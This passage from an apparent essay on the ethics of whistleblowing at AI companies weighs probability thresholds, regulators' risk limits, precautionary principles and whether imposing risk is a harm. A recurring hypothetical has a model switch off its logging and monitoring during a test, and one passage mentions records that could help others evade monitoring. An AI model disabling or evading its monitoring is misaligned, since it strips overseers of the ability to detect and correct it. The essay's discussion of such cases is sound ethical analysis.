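A 1% chance of catastrophe is 100 times Buffon's threshold, and most people who want to refuse the mugger have far smaller chances in mind. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives 1 in 10²⁰ as an example of a probability people are tempted to disregard. Probability discounting is therefore no reason to ignore a developer whose conduct carries a 1% risk of mass death.

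The chance that one employee's disclosure prevents the catastrophe can be much lower. In the previous section's illustration, one developer had a 1% risk of causing human extinction, and a disclosure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it, equal to Buffon's threshold. If the disclosure were a thousand times less effective, that chance would be 1 in 10 million.

| Event | Probability | If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 | If the threshold is 1 in a million |
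|---|---|---|---|
| The developer causes extinction | 1% | Counts | Counts |
| The disclosure prevents it | 1 in 10,000 | On the line | Counts |
| A much less effective disclosure prevents it | 1 in 10 million | Ignored | Ignored |

The less effective disclosure would still save 820 lives on average, more than eight times the number the employee thought would justify disclosing. Whether she may ignore those lives depends on how she applies a probability threshold. She could look at each option separately and ignore only the outcomes that are improbable under it. The chance of extinction is about 1% whether she speaks or stays silent, so she can't ignore extinction under either option, and even a very small difference in that chance counts in full. Alternatively, she could look at the chance that her disclosure prevents extinction. That chance is below both thresholds, so she would treat the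 benefit as zero.

Petra Kosonen argues that people can discount small probabilities and still have reason to protect future generations, according to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*.

The second method works badly when many people are in the employee's position. It does seem reasonable for someone who will lose her job, and perhaps her reputation, to want more than a 1 in 10 million chance that her disclosure matters. But suppose that 100 employees each know about a different fault, and that each fault accounts for a hundredth of the developer's 1% risk. If the threshold is slightly above 1 in 10,000, each of them can decide that her own disclosure is pointless. If all 100 therefore stay silent, the whole 1% risk remains, with 82 million expected deaths, even though it would disappear if they all spoke and the company fixed the faults.

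The first method avoids this but has other problems. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a release has a 1.01 in a million chance of killing everyone. A disclosure that lowered the chance to 0.99 in a million would save 164 lives on average. But because the remaining risk is now below the threshold, someone using this method counts it as zero and credits the disclosure with saving about 8,300 lives. A second disclosure that removed the remaining risk would save about 8,100 lives on average and get no credit. Barrington objects more generally that people who ignore improbable possibilities stop caring about the difference between a small risk and a much smaller one.

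An employee who doesn't use a threshold has neither problem. In the case of the 100 faults, she can assess either her own disclosure or a policy under which all 100 employees speak. If the effects of the disclosures simply add together, the policy has 100 times the benefits and 100 times the drawbacks, so she gets the same answer either way. People who discount small probabilities have to choose which to assess, and their choice can reverse the result.

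Seatbelts illustrate the case for assessing policies. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* notes that the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, but the risk on any one drive is tiny. A driver who ignored tiny risks might never wear a seatbelt. The post suggests that wearing one on a 500-mile drive reflects a general commitment to seatbelts, which makes sense because of the lifetime risk. It argues that this doesn't mean people should make arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit.

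An employee will probably blow the whistle only once, so she can't spread the risk over many similar decisions, as a driver does over a lifetime of trips. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that most people, even fairly cautious ones, would prefer to maximise expected value consistently when they think about a larger series of decisions. For whistleblowing, that series has to include other moral choices or other people's disclosures. A sceptic can reply that the employee doesn't control what other people do, and that a good policy may achieve nothing if nobody else follows it.

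Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the disclosures reduce the risk. If each of the 100 faults is dangerous by itself, an employee who reports hers removes a hundredth of the risk even if the other 99 stay silent. If a regulator would act only after 50 complaints, and she expects to be the only one who complains, her disclosure is probably futile. She should also consider whether the others would be reporting something new. A hundred copies of the same file are no more useful to a regulator than one, and might be much more harmful if the people holding them publish separately.

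So if the employee uses a threshold at all, it makes more sense to apply it to the chance that the developer causes a catastrophe than to the chance that her disclosure prevents one. The serious-harm criterion is also about the employer's conduct, and a company doesn't become less dangerous because one employee has little influence over it. Her influence still matters when she weighs the benefits of disclosure against the drawbacks, but it should count in proportion to its size. When it is extremely small, the best reason not to rely on it is usually that she can't tell whether disclosure would reduce the risk or increase it.

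### The limits that regulators use

Regulators in dangerous industries have had to decide how much risk is tolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report limits that include the following:

| Activity | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Not given |
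| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

The two regulators that set limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI employee has no agreed number to use. Koessler and colleagues also note that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few have systematically compared the costs and benefits.

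These limits also differ from the thresholds that philosophers propose. A regulator who tolerates a risk has decided that the activity is worth it or that reducing the risk further would cost too much, not that the risk should be treated as zero. In many industries, companies must keep reducing risks that fall between two limits until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

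The aviation limit is so low partly because people fly so much. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, a failure with a probability of 1 in a billion per hour would happen about once every 20 years. An aircraft also has many parts that could fail, so the limit for each has to be low enough to keep the total risk down, as in Parfit's reactor. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A limit is hard to interpret unless people know which dangers and what period it covers.

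When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI companies had no comparable figures and did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead published capability thresholds, which describe model abilities that trigger additional safeguards. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capability without stating a probability.

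Koessler and colleagues think capability thresholds are more practical for now than numerical limits on risk, because nobody can estimate the risks of AI reliably. They recommend using numerical limits to help set capability thresholds, and as one consideration among several in release decisions. They also warn that a numerical limit would encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. An insider might be the only person able to show that a company had done this. Without a numerical limit, she can show that her company ignored its capability threshold, but not that it took more risk than it had promised to allow.

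The best-known numerical limit for a risk to all of humanity comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, is supposed to have said that he would stop the work if the chance was more than about three in a million. The figure is second-hand and was reported many years after the decision, in a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton.

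The scientific record doesn't show that anyone calculated such a probability. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller argued that a fire could not spread because burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. They gave a margin of safety but no probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted that ignition had never been a real possibility.

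If Compton did use the limit, it was a loose one. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone meant 6,900 expected deaths. That chance was also 3,000 times the annual probability that the Swiss regulator considers unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people. Compton might have answered that losing the war to Germany would be worse, but the people at risk had no chance to say whether they agreed.

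## Does precaution justify disclosure when no reliable probability exists?

The limit attributed to Arthur Compton is useful only to someone who can estimate the chance of disaster, and an AI employee often can't. Suppose a new model switched off its logging software during a test, and nobody at the company can explain why. The company plans to release the model in two months without finding out why. An engineer can describe how such a model might do enormous damage before anyone noticed, but any probability she gave would be a guess. On the precautionary reading, her warning may still meet the serious-harm criterion, because a credible threat of catastrophe is enough.

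### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists speak of *risk* when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette wheel, and of *uncertainty* when people know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both drew this distinction in 1921. One of Keynes's examples of uncertainty was the prospect of a European war. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that AI may be another. He asks on what basis anyone could put the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years at 10% rather than 60%.

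Many economists deny that uncertainty in this sense exists. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability, since their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that a choice shows what somebody believes but doesn't show that the belief has any basis. If he offers you a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn and won't tell you how many balls are blue, you can still choose a colour, but nobody can infer from your choice what is in the urn.

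Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help either, because the result depends on how the engineer divides the possibilities. If she lists only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the probability of catastrophe is 50%. If she divides "no catastrophe" into nine different ways for things to go well, it is 10%.

But she may not need a precise probability. Sunstein calls uncertainty *bounded* when people know the range a probability falls in but nothing about where in that range it lies. The employee in the earlier example would break her promise if doing so saved at least 100 lives, so she needed to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 82 million. If she is confident that a release has at least a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone, and that her disclosure would remove at least a tenth of that chance, the reduction is at least 1 in 10 million. The expected-harm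 reading therefore supports disclosure whether the true chance is 1 in a million or 1 in 100. She needs a separate argument from precaution only if her range extends below the break-even point, say from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known official statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international agreement on the environment. Under it, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective environmental protection when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces such rules partly to past mistakes, including the failure to act on asbestos until it was too late for many people.

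This is a weak requirement. Turner and Hartzell (2004) note in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a person can comply with it and take no precautions, as long as he doesn't use scientific uncertainty as his excuse. Sunstein has dismissed weak versions of the principle as trivial because everybody already accepts them. But people who hold the strict reading of the serious-harm criterion don't accept them, since they think an employee must keep quiet until harm is more likely than not. A rule that excluded every warning without a reliable probability would also give companies a reason not to run the tests that might provide one.

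Turner and Hartzell recount that the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a condition about the damage, a condition about what people know, and a remedy. In the version he calls the catastrophe principle, the mere possibility of catastrophic damage is enough to require the remedy. Manson set out this version to criticise it, and few people would defend it. An employee who relied on it could justify disclosing almost anything.

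Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, defends a much narrower version. He imagines a choice between two options. Option A will get you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, B seems the sensible choice. It is also the choice recommended by *maximin*, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor rule in general, because it can sacrifice large benefits to avoid a slightly worse outcome that will almost certainly never happen. Gardiner therefore borrows three restrictions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth. He would apply maximin only if:

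1. nobody has reliable information about how likely the outcomes are;
2. the people deciding care little about what they might gain by taking the chance;
3. the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes; and
4. the threats are realistic.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes two precautionary principles of his own. Under the first, regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. The idea of an option fits the engineer's situation well. If she tells a regulator about the test in confidence, the regulator can decide whether to intervene before the release, but if she publishes everything she has, nobody can make it secret again.

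### The case for precautionary disclosure

An argument for disclosure on these grounds could run as follows:

1. The employer's conduct could cause a catastrophe through a credible mechanism, although nobody can reliably say how probable this is.
2. The catastrophe would be irreversible.
3. Disclosure would do comparatively little harm.
4. Somebody who doesn't yet know about the danger could do something about it if informed.
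5. When all this is true, the lack of a reliable probability doesn't make disclosure wrong.
6. So disclosure is permissible.

The second premise is easy to accept when the harm is mass death, but the fourth is easier to overlook. Turner and Hartzell complain that a well-known version of the principle requires precautions without specifying who must take them. The engineer usually can't delay the release herself, so her disclosure is a precaution only if it gets someone else to act. If no regulator has the power to intervene, or if the company's customers already know about the failed test, the fourth premise may be false.

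The fifth premise is the most contentious, and Gardiner's conditions are a good test of it. The engineer's case meets his first condition fairly well, because there is no record of similar releases from which to calculate a probability. It meets his third if the mechanism she has in mind would cause mass death.

His second condition is doubtful. It suits a person who gives up something he doesn't much want, but most of the losses from a disclosure fall on other people. Even if the engineer cares little about her employer's profits, her colleagues may care a great deal about their jobs. Sunstein also warns that eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. That is a serious objection to a disclosure intended to stop AI development altogether, but a much weaker one to a disclosure that might delay a single release until the company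 can explain a test result.

There is also a problem with the remedy. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, takes Gardiner's rule to apply only when the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe. No disclosure can promise that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe has a value of −1,000,000 and the ordinary harm of disclosing a value of −100:

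| | Disclosure prevents a catastrophe | No catastrophe either way | Catastrophe either way | Disclosure causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | −1,000,000 | 0 | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Disclose | −100 | −100 | −1,000,100 | −1,000,100 |

Even without the last column, maximin favours silence, because the worst outcome of disclosing is a catastrophe plus a broken promise, which is slightly worse than a catastrophe alone. Hardly anyone would consider that a good reason to keep quiet.

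Some defenders of precaution prefer *minimax regret*, which means keeping the largest possible regret as small as possible. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available option in the same column. In the first three columns, the engineer's regret could be as high as 999,900 if she stays silent but only 100 if she discloses, so she should disclose. This is a more sensible answer, and it doesn't require the disclosure to be certain to work. But if we include the last column, where disclosing could cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, her regret from disclosing could be 1,000,100, and the rule narrowly favours silence.

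### Precaution against disclosure

Manson makes the same kind of objection to the catastrophe principle by comparing it with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. Sunstein likewise objects that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, since both regulating and failing to regulate carry risks. A principle that forbids every possible cause of catastrophe would forbid the engineer both to speak and to stay silent, because speaking might help an attacker or speed up a race between companies, while silence might let a dangerous model out.

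One response is to ignore dangers with too little evidence behind them. Steel points out that this isn't enough, because the dangers of the precaution may have enough evidence too. Another response is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. That would be an odd argument for a whistleblower to use, because it would favour silence. She would be causing any harm that came from disclosing, but by staying silent she would usually only be failing to prevent harm.

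Steel replies that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means that, among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes how he applies this to climate change. Unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. Steel sees little basis for calling that large cost a catastrophe, so a principle against credible threats of catastrophe can support the tax without also opposing it.

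The engineer can apply the same test, starting with the rule that people should take precautions when there is a credible mechanism for mass death. The release meets that condition if her account of it is sound. A confidential report that the model switched off its monitoring, with no details of how, doesn't seem to meet it, because it is hard to describe a credible way for such a report to kill large numbers of people. The rule therefore counts for the report and not against it. If she instead published technical records that would let others build a model that evades monitoring, the rule would count both for and against publication, so publication would fail the test.

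This answers the paralysis objection in many realistic cases. The company can't defend secrecy just by calling it a precaution too, because secrecy fails the precautionary test if the release is a credible threat. But this answer depends on an asymmetry between the two dangers. If any useful warning would have to include the dangerous details, both speaking and staying silent would carry a credible threat of catastrophe.

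The engineer could then demand stronger evidence until only one of the two dangers qualified. Steel allows this, but to limit cheating he has people first choose the harm to avoid and then use the *least* demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent answer. But she is then asking which danger has better support, which is close to asking which is more likely. She still has to make some judgment about probability, although comparing two dangers is often easier than putting a number on either.

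### What makes a threat credible

Most defenders of precaution agree that a threat has to be more than merely possible. The philosopher David Resnik distinguishes *plausible* threats from *probable* ones. On his account, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as precedents, analogies with known cases or a good fit with accepted theory. A plausible threat may still be very unlikely. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version of the principle that requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to catastrophe.

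Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere shows how a mechanism can gain or lose credibility without anyone calculating a probability. The fear was reasonable in 1942 because physicists knew that nuclei in the air could release energy by fusing. The 1946 report gave a physical reason why the fire would die out. After that, a scientist raising the alarm would have had to find a mistake in the reasoning, not just repeat that nobody could be certain.

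By this standard, "advanced AI might kill everyone" is too general for a disclosure about one company. The engineer can say what the model did, whether it did so again when colleagues repeated the test, and what the company would fail to notice if it happened after release. She would also need to explain how undetected actions could lead to mass death, for instance what systems the model could reach and which safeguards it would have to defeat. If one step in her account requires the model to do something it has repeatedly failed to do in tests, the threat isn't credible yet.

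It is hard to say exactly how much evidence is enough. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the standard is too low, every risky activity counts as a threat, and if it is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has apparently judged its probability to be very low, even though the principle is supposed to apply when nobody can judge the probability. The two are consistent, because a person can know that a danger isn't negligible without knowing whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. But this means two honest people can disagree about whether a threat is credible and have no calculation to settle it.

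Past warnings give some reason for caution. Gardiner cited genetically modified crops as a good case for his principle, and the philosopher Jon Elster used nuclear power to argue for maximin. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. He also imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities. If it spends a great deal to eliminate one, it may have nothing left for other serious dangers, including some that are 90% likely. Similarly, an employee's credibility is limited, and she may use it up if she reports every catastrophe she can imagine.

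### Smaller breaches on weaker grounds

The economist Alan Randall states precautionary principles in a general form: evidence of a certain strength for a threat of a certain seriousness justifies a remedy of a certain strength. For whistleblowing, the remedy's strength can be the size of the breach, which depends on how much the employee reveals, how sensitive the information is, who receives it and whether anyone can limit its spread afterwards.

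At the lower end, the engineer could tell a regulator, in confidence, that the model switched off its monitoring in one test and that the company has no explanation. She would break her promise, but only by revealing one finding to people who can be required to keep it confidential. An unexplained result and a credible account of why it matters seem enough to justify this disclosure. She would only have to show that someone outside the company ought to investigate before the release, not that the model is dangerous.

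Publishing the full technical records would need far stronger grounds. It could expose trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety and help people evade monitoring, and no one could undo it. A guess about an unexplained test can't justify those risks, even if the feared catastrophe is the same size in both cases. If she had evidence that the company had repeated the test, found the same behaviour and hidden it from the regulator, she would have much better grounds to tell the public what had happened, though she still wouldn't need to publish how the model did it.

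Proportion still matters when the whole of humanity could die, even if any breach is tiny by comparison, because most of the benefit usually comes from the first, small breach. If the regulator can delay the release after reading two pages, publishing two thousand more adds harm without adding much safety. This argument is weaker if no regulator exists or the existing one can't act, because a small breach may then achieve nothing. The engineer then has a reason to look for another recipient, such as an independent safety researcher or a legislator with power to investigate. But the lack of an effective regulator doesn't make her evidence any stronger, so it isn't enough by itself to justify publishing everything.

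### Letting others check

People have to take most precautions before they know whether those precautions are needed. A government that bans a chemical gives up its benefits even if the chemical is harmless, and may never find out whether the ban was necessary. Disclosure differs because it can give other people the chance to find out whether the danger is real.

Randall thinks that a good remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more likely a remedy is to produce evidence, the less evidence he requires before using it. A confidential report prevents nothing by itself, but it fits this description unusually well because a competent regulator can repeat the test, ask the company for its records and estimate some of the unknown probabilities.

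The check can be useful even if the people involved disagree about the starting probability. Suppose a repeat test detects a real fault 90% of the time and wrongly reports a fault in 10% of sound models. One official thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has the fault, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 10. If the test reports a fault, the first should raise her estimate to about 0.9% and the second to 50%. If it finds nothing, their estimates should fall to about 0.01% and 1.2%. They still disagree, but both should change their estimates in the same direction, whatever the result.

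These are probabilities that the model has a fault, not that it will cause a catastrophe. A regulator can check whether a model evades monitoring, whether the company skipped a test and whether its safeguards work, but no test can establish the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity. The argument is therefore strongest for disclosures of specific findings and weakest for disclosures of an employee's general belief that her company is building something too dangerous.

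It also favours recipients who can do the checking. Publication would reach more experts but also attackers, and most readers couldn't repeat the test. Complete secrecy, however, prevents outsiders from checking the reasoning properly, as happened with the Citicorp Center.

If a competent regulator repeats the engineer's test properly and finds nothing wrong, she loses most of her precautionary case for a larger breach. If the regulator confirms the fault and does nothing, she has stronger evidence of danger and a better reason to go further. If the regulator never looks, she has no new evidence about the model, though she has learned something about the regulator.

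## Is exposing people to a risk already a harm?

Suppose the engineer's company releases the model without explaining the test result, and nothing bad happens. On the strict reading of the serious-harm criterion, she had no harm to report. But the company may still have risked other people's lives without asking them. Philosophers disagree about whether imposing such a risk harms people who end up unhurt, wrongs them, or does neither.

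In Bowen's (2022) example from *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Target is asleep when her housemate Shooter comes into her room, points a revolver at her and plays Russian roulette. No bullet fires, and Shooter never does it again. If Target hears about it in the morning, she may become frightened, buy a lock or move out. Those harms would come from her finding out. Philosophers call a risk *pure* if it doesn't lead to the harm it threatens and the person exposed never learns of it.

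Most of the people a reckless AI company endangered would be in Target's position, since few of them would ever hear about the failed test. If pure risk is itself a harm, the company has already harmed them, and an employee could meet the serious-harm criterion without predicting a catastrophe.

### Why risk might be a harm

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that risk is a harm. According to Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, she reasons that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one on them leaves them worse off. She also argues that people prefer not to be in danger, and that thwarting this preference harms them.

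Bowen replies that people usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. He compares Target to Dan, who wants it to snow so that he can go skiing. It snows, but Dan never goes, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, Target wants Shooter not to endanger her because she doesn't want to be hit, and she wasn't hit. Some people may want to avoid risk for its own sake, but it would be strange if Shooter harmed only them. Zhou defends the desire-based view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but acknowledges that it is widely unpopular.

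John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argues that risk reduces people's autonomy by taking away safe options. If someone lays a trap on a path, you can no longer safely walk there, even if you never meant to and don't know about the trap. This explains why some risks matter, but it doesn't fit Roulette well, because Target was asleep and wasn't choosing anything. Placani (2017) makes a similar objection in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, using the example of a gunman who fires at a person in a coma. The victim has no freedom of movement to lose, yet the shot is plainly serious even if it misses.

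A comment on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives a counterexample to Oberdiek's account. In it, you are sitting in a chair and intend to stay there. One enemy aims a gun that will kill you only if you sit still. Another builds a device that will kill you if you move at all. The device takes away every option except the one you are using, so on that account it should be much worse than the gun, even though the gun is the one that will probably kill you. The risk of an AI catastrophe is also hard to describe as a lost option, because there is no path that people could avoid to stay safe.

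Placani thinks some risks harm people by denying their equal moral worth. She mainly has in mind people who endanger others in order to hurt them. On her account, an attempted murderer harms his victim even if he misses and she never knows, because he has treated her as a target. Few would accuse AI developers of trying to kill anyone. Placani allows that reckless or negligent risks can damage dignity too, but doesn't say which ones do. Bowen objects that endangering people is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to do it, so the disrespect can't be the source of the duty.

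### Why it probably isn't one

In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), Perry denies that risk is a harm. As Placani presents his argument, harming someone means setting back a core interest, such as life, health or freedom from severe pain. People do have an interest in not being at risk, but it derives from their interest in not being injured, and setting back a derivative interest isn't a harm. Placani, who thinks dignity is a core interest, objects that Perry assumes what he needs to prove by starting from the premise that risk affects no core interest.

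Bowen has a more general argument that doesn't depend on any list of interests. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% chance of electrocution and another to a 25% chance, and both get the same shock. If the shock is a harm of 100 and the risk is a further harm in proportion to its probability, the first person has suffered 150 and the second 125. But they have the same injuries, and it seems wrong to say one was harmed more.

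Finkelstein and Placani answer that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each person suffers a total harm of 100. Bowen points out that the shock would then make the first person worse off by only 50, because the risk had already harmed her by 50, but would make the second worse off by 75. It is hard to see why the same shock should do less harm to someone who was more likely to get it.

Rowe's objection concerns timing. Beth builds a lottery machine with twenty balls that will shoot Adam if it draws number 13. It draws another ball, and Adam never knows. Rowe asks when the risk harmed him. It can't have been before the machine started, when there was no risk, or after the draw, when the outcome was settled. That leaves the time when the balls were tumbling. But if a perfect predictor had already told someone looking after Adam's interests that number 13 would not come out, that person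 wouldn't have paid anything to stop the machine.

In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies that if anyone could know this, Adam was never at risk. He takes the objective probability of an event to be how likely an ideal reasoner would think it after learning all the relevant facts that anyone could know. Facts about the world determine that probability, much as they determine the temperature, so a high probability of harm can set back Adam's interest in safety even if nobody has noticed it.

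This may make the claim that risk can be a harm defensible, but it also makes the claim of little use to a whistleblower. When an AI employee says a release carries a 1% risk, much of that 1% reflects what she and her colleagues don't know about the model. Someone with all the facts might put the risk at zero, or at 90%. The employee can't tell which, so she can't tell whether her company has harmed anyone.

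### A wrong without a harm

In another of Rowe's examples, Beth means to load one bullet into a revolver but loads a blank by mistake. She aims at Adam and pulls the trigger. Adam was never in danger of a bullet, but Beth clearly wronged him, because she had every reason to think she might kill him. Judging an act by what someone had reason to believe is much more useful to the employee than judging it by the actual danger. The employee may never learn how dangerous a model really was, but she can find out from test results and emails what her company had reason to believe about it.

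One can reject the view that risk is a harm and still think that imposing it is often wrong. *On the harm of imposing risk of harm* concludes that risk is harmful only in a narrow range of cases, so its harmfulness can't be the general reason why imposing it is wrong. *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari 2024) develops a simpler explanation, that it is wrong to risk killing someone because it is wrong to kill them.

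Rowe thinks that a risk is less objectionable if it isn't also a harm, and this seems right when we compare a risk with an actual injury. Shooter would have done something far worse to Target if the gun had fired. But if how wrong it is to risk something depends on how bad that thing is, a company that recklessly risks mass death commits a serious wrong even when everyone survives.

The law of damages is stricter. Adar and Ronen Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, which allows people to sue those who have wronged them. This requirement makes sense if lawsuits are meant to compensate people for losses, but it makes less sense as a condition for warning them, since a warning does the most good before any loss occurs.

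### When people may put others at risk

Exposing people to a risk does not always wrong them. Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, notes that risk permeates modern life, from cars and high-speed transport to chemicals and large building projects. A rule against imposing any risk would stop people from driving to work. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, distinguishes risks that people may impose only on those who consent from risks they may impose without consent.

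Consent is the clearest justification for exposing people to a risk, but an AI company can't ask 8.2 billion people, and a single refusal would be a veto. The nearest substitute is permission from an accountable government that knows the facts. A company can't claim this permission if it hides a failed test from its regulator.

When people have not consented to a risk, whether imposing it is justified depends largely on who benefits. In their survey of the philosophical literature on imposing risk, Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff discuss shared benefits and fair distribution as possible justifications. For example, drivers endanger one another, but nearly all of them benefit from being able to drive. Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Building an AI system that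 might cause human extinction could pass this test if the benefits were large and widely shared, but it would be harder to justify to a farmer who will never use the technology and would die with everyone else.

### How serious is the risk to each person?

Risk analysts use a unit called the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. A 1% chance of death is 10,000 micromorts. By official counts, about 40,000 people a year died on US roads in the early 2020s, out of a population of roughly 335 million, so the average American's risk from road travel was about 120 micromorts a year. In Great Britain, with about 1,600 deaths a year, it was about 24. A 1% chance of death is equal to the average person's risk from more than 80 years of travel on American roads, or about 400 years on British ones.

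In the earlier illustration, one developer had a 1% chance of causing human extinction, so each person alive had a 1% chance of dying because of that developer. That risk is serious for each person, regardless of how many others share it. Even spread over 25 years of the company's conduct, it would come to 400 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) a year, more than three times the average American's risk of dying on the roads. A surgeon who took a 1% chance of killing a patient without telling her would have wronged her gravely, even if she recovered.

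This no longer holds if the disaster is smaller. A release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 random people would expose each person on Earth to only about 0.001 micromorts, roughly what the average American gets from five minutes of ordinary exposure to traffic. Whether anyone could reasonably object to such a release depends on how we think about the people who might die.

Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare people's complaints one at a time rather than adding them together, so a million headaches never outweigh one death. *Ex ante* contractualists, such as Johann Frick, judge complaints by each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, so a small chance of death makes for a small complaint. *Ex post* contractualists judge complaints by what actually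 happens to people, so someone who dies has a very strong complaint, however unlikely her death was. When it is uncertain whether anybody will die, they may weight that complaint by the probability that somebody will.

| | Each person's risk (*ex ante*) | Chance that somebody dies (*ex post*) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty fuel tank in a million cars | 10 micromorts a year | Almost certain |
| AI release that might kill 10,000 people | About 0.001 micromorts | 1 in 1,000 |
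| AI developer that might kill everyone | 10,000 micromorts | 1 in 100 |

For extinction, the two methods give the same answer, because either everyone dies or nobody does. For the smaller disaster, the *ex post* complaint is 820,000 times as strong.

The *ex post* method seems too strict for ordinary life. Suppose a vaccine would save ten million children from going deaf in one ear, but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them. Many parents would reasonably choose it. But about ten children would die, and the *ex post* method would forbid the vaccine because each death is worse than any other child's deafness. The *ex ante* method allows the vaccine, but only because nobody knows which children are at risk. If a cheap blood test could identify the ten, giving them the vaccine would be wrong. A company could exploit this by avoiding tests that would show who is most exposed.

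The fuel tank case is also a problem for *ex ante* contractualists. Ten micromorts is less than a tenth of the risk an American already faces on the roads each year, so hardly any driver could call the danger serious for her alone. She could still call it unjustified, because removing it is worth $118 a year to her at the US Department of Transportation's value of $11.8 million for a statistical life, and a metal shield might cost much less. But the number of people at risk has to count as well. If a whistleblower could count only risks that are serious for each person, she would struggle to justify reporting the defective car, which is the model case for the whole criterion.

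### Boisjoly's testimony

Michael Davis, the critic of the harm condition mentioned earlier, thinks that whistleblowing is better understood as a response to wrongdoing than as a way to prevent harm. His main case is Roger Boisjoly, an expert on rocket seals at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's boosters. Boisjoly and other engineers had advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. After a seal failed and seven people died, he told the presidential commission what had happened. *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster* (Russell Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican, 1989) reports that his testimony indicated that top managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol had known about problems with the seals.

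Boisjoly testified too late to save the crew, yet people regard him as a model whistleblower. Davis calls this kind of difficulty the paradox of missing harm. Boisjoly's testimony did help prevent a false official record, but Davis argues that if a false record counted as a harm, "harm" would mean little more than "moral wrong".

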